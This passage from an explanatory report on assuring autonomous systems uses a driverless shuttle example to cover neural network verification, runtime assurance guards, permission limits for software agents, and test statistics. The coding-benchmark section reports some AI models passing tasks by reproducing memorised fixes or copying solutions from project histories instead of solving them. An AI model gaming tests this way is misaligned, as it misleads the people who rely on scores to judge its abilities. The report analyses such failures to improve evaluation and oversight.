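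The size of the network predicts difficulty less well than one might expect. In the table below, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to settle | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Whether turn advice obeys stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Whether a car in a generated image appears at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
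| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Whether an indoor object keeps its label when the camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Whether a small photograph keeps its label when pixels change slightly | 160 of 200 |

The overall 94% depends heavily on who chose the problems. Proposers removed some easy ones, and a special set of 60 included problems that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The winner settled 38 of those. A deliberately simple tool, which tries an attack and then one round of bounds, settled 46% of all problems. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so the elaborate methods are most useful for proofs.

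### Proofs around photographs

The image problems mostly concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and checks whether the network's label can change. For the shuttle, engineers might prove, for each of 10,000 photographs of pedestrians, that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of full brightness cannot make the network miss the pedestrian.

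When a pedestrian moves 10 cm to the left, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows, so the proof does not cover the new image. The regions can be very small even when they describe physical movement. Some MetaRoom problems allow the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre, which the shuttle covers in about a millionth of a second.

A robustness proof also doesn't show that a component's output is correct. A component that reports a pedestrian in every image is perfectly robust, because its output never changes. If a network mistakes a person with a sheet of cardboard for street furniture, a robustness proof shows only that it will keep making that mistake on similar images.

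To prove that a system detects pedestrians, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one, which nobody has. Bloomfield and Fletcher's team conclude that robustness around individual points does not support a claim about the system's robustness. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision components inherently cannot be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though engineers may be able to state useful properties for planning components. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately call what verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications".

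In slides for the Topos Institute (2025), Daggitt divides the missing argument into three layers. A network proof covers the network's numerical inputs and outputs. An embedding proof connects those numbers to quantities in the problem, such as a person's distance. An environment proof then shows that the whole system behaves safely in its surroundings. VNN-COMP tools supply the network proof. For the shuttle's cameras, the embedding proof would have to account for how coats, rain and low sun affect the pixels.

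One way around this is to put a second network in front of the one being verified, trained to generate images from a few meaningful numbers. In the cGAN problems, the generator's inputs are the distance to a car and four numbers that vary the scene, and the tools check whether the distance predicted from the generated image is close to the one requested. The tools proved that it is for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12. This check is more relevant than one on pixel changes, but it covers only scenes the generator can produce, so a proof doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

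Training a network to be easier to verify also helps, but it lowers accuracy. Ladner and Kaulen's report includes networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could guarantee its answers for 66% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57% correctly, with a guarantee for 35%.

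### The controller and the vehicle together

Even a correct controller can cause a collision if the vehicle responds slowly. Closed-loop reachability analysis calculates every state the controller and vehicle together could reach from a range of starting states.

Suppose the shuttle is 13.9 to 14.1 metres from a person and moving at 7.9 to 8.1 m/s. After 0.1 seconds without braking, it is between 13.9 − 0.81 = 13.09 and 14.1 − 0.79 = 13.31 metres away, so the range has widened from 20 to 22 cm. By the end of the half-second reaction time, it is 30 cm wide. The verifier must then repeatedly bound the controller's output over the whole range and feed the result into the vehicle's equations. The bounds are somewhat too wide each time, so after enough steps they may include a collision that could never happen.

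*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. In one, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls a car that is following another at a set speed of 30 m/s. The car ahead suddenly slows, and the tools have to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s that is 52 metres, and the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart.

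This is much closer to the shuttle's safety constraint than a proof about pixels is. However, the controller receives the true distance and speed as numbers. If a camera supplied them and missed the car ahead, the cars could collide even though the proof was still valid. Leahy and colleagues describe a similar problem with the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Engineers may be able to verify the seeing, the deciding and the stopping separately, but Leahy's group considers the results hard to combine because each concerns a different kind of thing.

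According to Farrell and colleagues, the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried verification by analysis and proof on a real, low-cost underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle has no GPS, relies on sonar, and moves through currents that its designers only partly understand. Researchers verified the networks that pick out regions in the sonar data and some aspects of the closed loop. To deal with the uncertain surroundings, they calculated reachable states during operation rather than only beforehand. They included this work in a structured safety argument alongside fault handling, battery management and runtime monitoring, which suggests that much of the safety case depended on methods other than proof.

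### Code that arrives with its proof

The conventional parts of an autonomous system are better candidates for proof, but few organisations have proved much of their code, because the work is slow and needs specialists. AI may change this. If a language model writes both a program and its proof, a separate checker can accept or reject the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests this with 12,504 formal specifications. The model receives a specification and has to produce a program that the checker accepts. Success depended greatly on the language:

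| Language | Success rate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, designed for verification | 82.2% | Uniform mathematical number types |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44.2% | Proofs must deal with machine details such as overflow |
| Lean, a theorem prover | 26.8% | Models have seen mostly mathematical proofs in it |

These figures count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. On an easier task, where the model was given a Dafny program and only had to help the checker verify it, the best single model improved from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. But success on a new set of Lean problems was only 7.6%, so there are large differences within the averages. The models tested are also more than a year old.

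Each task came with a specification. Language models had translated some of the specifications from one formal language to another, not always well. The quality of a specification matters because the checker only compares the program with the specification and can't detect whether the specification matches what the user wanted. Suppose the shuttle's engineers ask for a function that finds the distance to the nearest person, and specify only that the result must not exceed the distance to anyone on the object list. A function that always returns zero provably meets this specification. The engineers also need to require that somebody on the list is at the returned distance.

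Having the model write the specification too would save more labour but remove the independent standard for checking the code. As of 2026, stating the right theorem seems to be at least as hard for AI agents as proving it. A sensible division of labour is for people to write and review the specification, which is usually shorter than the code, and for models to do the rest.

AI has also begun to write the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. But nobody proved Vibecheck correct, so if it wrongly reported a property as proved, the organisers would notice only if another tool found a counterexample or they already knew the answer.

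### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from programs to what powerful AI systems do in the world. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

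Proof is attractive because safety would no longer depend on having failed to find a problem. Understanding the AI's inner workings would also matter less, because the proof could be about its outputs or a plan it proposes.

The main objection is about the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that the physical world is too complex, and our measurements too incomplete, for strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require modeling human biology in extraordinary detail. Leahy's group, which does not oppose verification, also considers it inherently impossible to model aspects of an environment that nobody knows about.

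Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow a range of possible behaviour wherever knowledge is poor, and the proof must then hold for that whole range. Engineers can also monitor whether events still fit the model, and switch to a safe fallback when they don't. People can inspect and criticise an explicit model, which they can't easily do with assumptions hidden inside a neural network.

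The reply works well for some systems, but cautious assumptions can also make it impossible to prove that a useful system is safe, as the shuttle shows. Its designers assumed that pedestrians move at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing one metre from the shuttle's path could therefore be in it within a third of a second, before the shuttle has begun to brake. If the world model allows every bystander to do this, no proof can rule out a collision at any useful speed. Assuming instead that people on the pavement stay there makes the proof possible, but the assumption will sometimes be false. The planners can put up a fence, or prove only that the shuttle brakes within half a second.

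So the proposal seems most promising where the relevant world is small or artificial, such as a computer network, a chip, or a fenced machine. For an AI that advises millions of people, nobody has a world model that would support a useful guarantee, and it is unclear whether anyone could build one. Better AI might help build it, but people would still need a way to check whether the model is right.

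### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Systems with proofs can still have bugs, even in software, where the world model is comparatively simple. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results.

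None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layers of unproved code that connected the proved parts to the network, disk and operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In Chapar, for example, a duplicated network packet could make the stored data inconsistent, because the proved part relied on each packet arriving at most once. In another case, a crash of the prover could be mistaken for a successful proof.

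The shuttle could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers prove that the decision logic orders a stop whenever the object list contains a person in the path. The proof assumes the list is current. If the computer slows down on a hot day, perception delivers its list late, and the logic reads the previous one, which is empty. The shuttle then doesn't brake, even though the proof is correct.

Rounding also limits what a proof covers, because verifiers often treat a network's calculations as exact when computers round them. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could in principle count as right. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting the tolerance widen those limits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.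 A proof about the shuttle's network on the training computer may therefore not hold on the vehicle's less precise computer.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version with a last-minute bug, gave 955 such answers, but even NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. To catch these errors, the competition includes problems with known answers and problems with hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that an independent program can check, as Lean already does.

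Fonseca's study also suggests focusing tests on the boundaries between proved and unproved code. The researchers built a testing toolkit that did this, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The shuttle's engineers can similarly list every assumption in a proof and assign a test or a runtime check to each one. The assumption that the object list is less than 0.1 seconds old would be near the top, and a timestamp is enough to check it.

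## Guarding a component that cannot be verified

If a timestamp check finds that the object list is more than 0.1 seconds old, it can apply the brakes as well as report the broken assumption. Engineers can guard a whole component in a similar way when they can't verify it, a practice called runtime assurance. They leave the component in control and add a simpler system, called a runtime guard, that monitors it and takes over when the vehicle gets too close to a limit.

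### From a sorting program to aircraft

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a programmer who has a slow sorting program that is proved correct and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The programmer can still use the fast one, because checking that a list is in order takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. That check would miss an ordered list of different items, so a small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.

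A steering or braking command is harder to check because there is often no single correct answer. In Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, a monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in after carrying out the command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, a 2022 paper on such filters, gives the switching rule, which in words is:

- If the predicted next state is in the safe set, send the main controller's command.
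- Otherwise, send the backup controller's command.

The safe set contains the states from which the vehicle can keep meeting its safety requirements from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because nothing can stop it in time.

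Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

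ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the design into requirements for unmanned aircraft. It calls for four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this architecture back to Simplex and explain that the guard's parts need the same level of assurance that the function they protect would normally require.

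The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can steer a system to a fail-safe condition. It also recommends the method for testing, because testers can try riskier behaviour when a reliable safeguard can intervene. The drawbacks it lists include extra computing, a more complex system, and the work of verifying the wrapper itself.

The main advantage of guarding a learned component is that engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof about the guard. They still have to test the retrained component, because if it misses more people than before, the guard will have to act more often and will have more chances to fail.

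### The shuttle's switching distance

Suppose the shuttle's guard has its own distance sensor, its own small computer and a direct connection to the brakes. It checks the path every 0.1 seconds. At 8 m/s it needs these allowances:

| Allowance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Stopping, including half a second for the guard and brakes to respond | 12 |
| Margin in front of the person | 2 |
| Sensor error | 1 |
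| Travel before the next check | 0.8 |
| **Switching distance** | **15.8** |

If the sensor reads 15.8 metres, the person may be only 14.8 metres away. By the next check the shuttle will have moved 0.8 metres, leaving 14, which is exactly enough to stop with 2 metres to spare. So the guard can let the main controller carry on while the reading is above 15.8 metres, and must brake when it is 15.8 metres or less.

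If the sensor error doubles to 2 metres, the switching distance becomes 16.8 metres, and the extra metre causes more needless stops. The guard makes no predictions, so it brakes for anyone still in the path, even someone the main controller correctly predicts will leave in time. A stop is needless if the person would have left while the shuttle was still more than 14 metres away. Suppose that for each metre of distance, one such person leaves the path every 200 hours. With the original sensor, the guard brakes 1.8 metres early and makes 0.9 needless stops per 100 hours. With the worse sensor, it brakes 2.8 metres early and makes 1.4, which is over the specification's limit of one.

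The main controller can avoid some of these stops by slowing down sooner. At 7 m/s the switching distance is only 13.3 metres, so slowing slightly gives the person more time to move out of the way. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the main system must account for the guard's behaviour for this reason.

The guard can also interrupt ordinary stops. If the shuttle brakes gently at 2 m/s² and aims to stop exactly 2 metres from someone, the guard will take over at about 6 m/s and brake hard, because the person is then within the switching distance for that speed. To avoid this even when the sensor reads a metre short, the main controller has to aim to stop nearly 5 metres away. Engineers who design the guard separately and add it at the end probably won't notice the problem until the shuttle is carrying passengers.

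ASTM distinguishes the threshold that triggers the guard, here 15.8 metres, from the bound the guard must protect, here 2 metres. The shuttle may cross the threshold in normal operation, but if it crosses the bound, the guarded system has failed. Designers following the standard also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. The shuttle's guard could keep control until the vehicle has stopped and the path has been clear for several seconds, which would also protect someone who bends down and briefly disappears from view.

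### What has been verified

Engineers can now prove a statement about the shuttle that doesn't depend on the neural network. The proof assumes that a person is standing in the path beyond the switching distance, the guard's sensor locates them to within a metre, the guard runs every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes deliver a deceleration of 4 m/s² within half a second. Under these assumptions, the shuttle stops at least 2 metres short of the person, whatever the main controller does.

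This result covers every mistake the main controller could make in that situation, but it holds only if the guard's sensor detects the person, braking is safe, and the switch happens in time.

The guard also has to work when the main component fails. The shuttle's budget allows 6 missed people per 100,000. If the main perception component misses 100, the guard has to catch at least 94 of them. A test in which the guard detects 99% of ordinary pedestrians doesn't show that it can, because the 100 people the main component misses may be unusually hard to see.

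### When the guard does not see the person

Some guards can work without recognising objects. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation can check its position, and conventional guidance can bring it back. A guard for a car, however, has to locate people, which usually takes the same kind of learned perception that engineers wanted to guard.

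A guard that reads the main system's object list is little help here. It can stop the shuttle from driving into a person on the list, but if perception missed the person, the guard will calculate that the road is clear.

The shuttle's separate sensor avoids this by applying the simple rule about objects taller than 30 cm. Such a sensor is easier to assure, but its interventions are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in American tests, similar emergency braking in ordinary cars worked moderately well against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They describe being torn between guards that engineers can assure but passengers may not accept, and guards with learned perception that work more smoothly but nobody can assure.

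Their compromise is modelled on nuclear power stations, which have an operating control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown. In a car, the middle layer could use learned perception of a different design from the main system's. If the main system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the middle layer could change lanes as a precaution, so the emergency brake doesn't have to act. The middle layer needs only modest reliability, since its job is to make emergency stops rare. The final claim of safety still depends on the emergency brake and is limited by any hazards the brake can't detect.

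The planners could also change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle might run on its own isolated track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception. This shuttle would be the easiest to assure, but it might no longer reach the places people want to go.

### When there is no safe way to stop

Braking suits the shuttle on most of its route because a stationary shuttle rarely hurts anyone, but it is the wrong response on a railway crossing. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the F-16's backup had to be a manoeuvre that began while there was still enough height to complete it.

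Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. The designers accept losing the drone because it flies over unpopulated land, but the guard has to act before the drone reaches a town. When something fails, such as the signal, the mine-inspection drone in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues retraces its path home and lands. It has to fly back through the tunnels without GPS, and it could hit the same walls and equipment as on the way out. The engineers therefore have to assure the fallback almost as if it were a separate mission.

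For each place and condition, designers need both a monitor that can detect the danger and a recovery action that works. F3269 calls the region where they have both the system's coverage, and allows the guarded system to operate only there. For the shuttle, with a railway crossing added to the route, part of the analysis might be:

| Place or condition | Can the guard detect a person? | Is full braking safe? | Covered? |
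|---|---|---|---|
| Open street, dry or wet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bend with parked vans | Not behind the vans | Yes | No |
| Railway crossing | Yes | No, the shuttle may stop on the rails | No |
| Ice | Yes | No, the shuttle may slide | No |

The planners can fill a gap by adding another monitor or recovery action. At the crossing, for example, the shuttle could wait until the far side is clear, then cross without stopping on the rails. If they don't fill the gap, they have to remove the place or condition where it occurs from the operating domain.

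A series of individually safe actions can also end badly. The shuttle could take a long detour safely and then run out of charge in a tunnel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most guards for driving deal with immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

### When the switch comes too late

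The switching distance is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. In the worst case, the guard brakes when the person is 14 metres away. If worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the shuttle needs 4 + 10.7 = 14.7 metres to stop and is still moving at 2 m/s when it reaches the person. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. They suggest using a model that covers a range of possible behaviour, which here would mean planning for the weakest brakes the operator permits.

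The calculation also assumes that the person doesn't walk towards the shuttle. 2.6 seconds can pass between the last check and the end of braking, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.9 metres in that time. Allowing for this would raise the switching distance to 19.7 metres and cause more needless stops.

The planned speed of 6.2 m/s at the hedge is also slightly too fast when the shuttle relies on the guard, because the guard may detect a person 0.1 seconds late. The shuttle has to slow to about 5.9 m/s there.

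A fault in the main system can also delay the guard. If both run on the same computer and perception uses all of that computer's capacity on a hot day, the guard may miss several checks. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component and that the simple component always runs on time. Separate hardware makes both easier to prove. Under F3269, designers count the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

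### Faults put in on purpose

Engineers can test a guard by causing the failures it should catch. They might delete a person from the shuttle's object list, freeze a speed reading or delay a message, then see whether the guard brakes in time.

Researchers built the debris-removal robot's monitors with a tool called ROSMonitoring and then tested them. Farrell and colleagues report that the monitors could detect injected faults. This is good evidence that the monitors worked on those faults, but because the researchers chose them, it doesn't give a detection rate for faults in orbit.

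The same monitors reported violations when the real gripper reached less force than it had in simulation. If they had also controlled the gripper, they could have aborted grasps that the engineers later decided were good enough. It seems wise to have a new guard only report violations on the real machine for a while before giving it control.

A second robot study used ROSMonitoring in ARIAC, an industrial robotics competition set in a simulated warehouse. The monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits derived from safety standards for robots that work near people. Farrell and colleagues describe no injected faults or hardware trial here, so the study mainly shows that engineers can add such a monitor to a realistic robot task. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers enforcement as well as monitoring.

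### Software agents

A software agent, such as a program that books travel or updates customer records, can also have a guard. The simplest kind limits the agent's permissions. An agent that answers questions about bookings needs permission to read the records but not to delete them. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money, the system can set a maximum amount or require a person's approval.

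Like the shuttle's guard, these limits are appealing because they don't require anyone to understand the component being guarded, in this case the agent. But someone has to list the irreversible actions correctly. Sending an email looks more routine than deleting a file, but it can't be undone, whereas a deleted file can be restored if there is a backup.

A safe fallback is harder to define for an agent than for the shuttle. Engineers can't calculate when to switch to the fallback, because no equation gives how close an agent is to causing harm. Steps that are harmless individually may do damage in combination. Stopping can also cause harm. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and the guard halts it halfway, some customers may have two records and others none. Designers can reduce this problem by having the agent work on a copy, or by grouping changes so that either all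 take effect or none do. If the agent has already sent messages to customers, the best available fallback may be for a person to write and apologise.

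## Designing tests and knowing what a pass means

Engineers have to test guards and fallbacks before anyone relies on them. The shuttle's guard, for example, has to catch at least 94 of every 100 people that the main perception component misses, and no proof shows that it does.

A test begins with a claim that some result could contradict. "The brakes work well" is too vague for that. A usable claim for the whole shuttle is that when a person steps into its path at least 14 metres ahead, within the operating domain, it stops at least 2 metres short of them in all but 10 of 100,000 cases. Before the first run, the engineers choose the scenarios and write down how they will judge each run. If they wait until afterwards to decide that a wobbling dummy disqualifies a run, they will probably notice more wobbles in the runs that went badly.

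They then run the tests, record the exact software and hardware versions, and judge the results. After every change, they rerun every test, because retraining the perception system to detect one group of people better can make it worse at detecting another.

Repeating every test is expensive, so a team might run its simulated tests every night and use the track only for versions it intends to release. The team also needs new scenarios each time, because if engineers keep fixing failures on the same set, they will end up with a shuttle that handles those scenarios but not necessarily others.

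### Judging a result without an answer key

A laser beside the track can serve as the test oracle for the 2-metre rule, but nobody can measure the correct speed for passing a group of children who might run into the road.

Engineers can sometimes check how two outputs relate without knowing whether either is right. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, adding rain to a recorded scene should never make the shuttle drive faster. If it passes the children at 5 m/s in the original and at 7 m/s in the rain, at least one of those speeds is wrong. But a shuttle that ignores people altogether would still pass this test, because it would drive at the same speed in both scenes.

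A reference model is a second program whose answers are compared with those of the program being tested. It can be useful even if it is too slow for the road or relies on information the shuttle lacks, such as everyone's true position. But the two programs may make the same mistake. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

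When human judges assess recorded journeys, engineers should measure how often two judges agree, but agreement can be high by chance. If each judge approves 90% of journeys, they would agree 82% of the time even if they chose which to approve at random, so 85% agreement is poor.

An AI model can judge far more journeys than people can, but its errors need to be measured. Suppose it flags 80% of the bad journeys and 2% of the good ones in a set that people have already judged. It then flags 5% of 10,000 new journeys. If x is the true share of bad journeys among the new ones, then 0.8x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.05, so x is about 3.8%.

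This correction helps little when failures are rare. If 1 journey in 10,000 is bad, the judge will flag about 200 good ones and has a one-in-five chance of missing the bad one. People can review everything it flags, but they won't see what it missed. The measured harm rate also depends on how strict the judge is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the scoring rule defines which events count as harm, so a harm rate has no meaning without the rule.

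### Two coding benchmarks with broken tests

AI developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, to compare models. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality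 that nobody had requested. For one problem, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned only one.

Those 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may therefore not have existed.

Some models also passed without solving the problem. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

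OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best model had scored 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

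One explanation is that some tests were too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1%. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tests that were too easy to pass.

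The shuttle's engineers can check their oracle by giving it runs whose correct verdicts they already know, such as a good stop and a staged near miss. They should also examine a sample of passes, because an audit that starts from failures, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient.

### Choosing the scenarios

Suppose the engineers describe each crossing by ten factors, such as light, rain, clothing and walking speed, and give each factor four values. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At two minutes per test, running them all would take four years without a break.

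For a system with ten factors that take four values each, covering every pair of values from different factors takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. Any two factors have 16 combinations of values, so engineers need at least 16 tests. Each test covers one combination for each of the 45 pairs of factors, but 16 tests can't cover every combination for all 45 pairs. In practice, engineers need a few dozen.

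Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), examined failures in four kinds of software and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of them. This is encouraging for ordinary programs, but a test set for the shuttle designed around pairs of values may not include a combination of three, such as a person carrying cardboard in the rain under a low sun.

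Alternatively, engineers can draw crossings at random from recordings of the real route. Of these methods, only this one gives a failure rate directly, but it is poor at finding rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Random samples also contain few people from small groups. If 1 in 100 people who cross uses a wheelchair, 30,000 random crossings include about 300 wheelchair users. A component that misses 1 wheelchair user in 200 would have a 22% chance of detecting all 300. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assigns each random test to a class within the operating domain, and a similar tally would show the engineers how little evidence they have for each group.

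Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to look for failures. The program controls the simulated pedestrians and sensor errors, and earns a reward for bringing the shuttle closer to a collision through a likely sequence of events. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. A deep reinforcement learning search found likelier collisions than an older search method did, in fewer simulator runs. Engineers still have to review the results, because a program rewarded for collisions might make a pedestrian walk into a parked shuttle. The method also doesn't measure how often failures happen.

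Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in tests, then corrects the results to match how often those conditions normally occur. Suppose a low sun affects 1 crossing in 1,000, and the shuttle fails on 1 in 20 of those. The engineers run 1,000 tests and use a low sun in half of them, which is 500 times its normal share. They see about 25 failures and count each as 1/500 of a failure, so the estimated rate is (25 / 500) / 1,000, or 5 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 crossings to produce as many failures.

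Ding Zhao and colleagues reported a larger gain in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2017). In their simulations of cars cutting in, 1,000 miles exposed the automated vehicle to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of normal driving. But the gain applies only to dangers that testers thought to make more common. In the shuttle example, only 500 tests cover conditions other than a low sun, and a shuttle that fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary crossings would have about a 61% chance of passing all 500.

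### What a clean run supports

Suppose the shuttle fails independently with probability p on each demand. The probability that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

The shuttle is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, so the engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show that it meets this limit. Perception's share of the risk budget is 6 in 100,000, and testing that share requires the 50,000 crossings listed in the assurance case. On the street, with one demand every 10 hours, 30,000 demands take 300,000 hours, or 18 months for the fleet of fifty. On a track, at two minutes each, they take 1,000 hours.

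Failures raise the number of demands needed:

| Failures seen | Demands needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The 95% confidence level is a property of the test, not the probability that the shuttle meets the limit. A shuttle with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the 30,000-demand test one time in twenty. If a company tests twenty such versions and reports only the one that passed, that pass doesn't support the bound.

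Shuttles that meet the required failure rate often fail the same test. One that fails on 1 demand in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the engineers would have to run about 194,000 demands and allow up to 12 failures.

They also have to fix the length of the test in advance. If they planned to run 30,000 demands and extend the test to 47,400 if one failure occurred, a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance more.

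*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers draw inputs at random, update the bound as they go, and stop when it drops below a limit chosen beforehand. The bound stays valid however often they check it. A version of the method accepts an imperfect AI judge. The method suits software agents, because developers often can't list the ways an agent might fail. The bound doesn't cover known kinds of failure, so testers may still have plenty of those to fix when they stop.

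A small test without failures tells people almost nothing about rare harms, as with the shuttle's 2,000-hour pilot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proves more generally that for any fixed number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which observing no harms isn't informative.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

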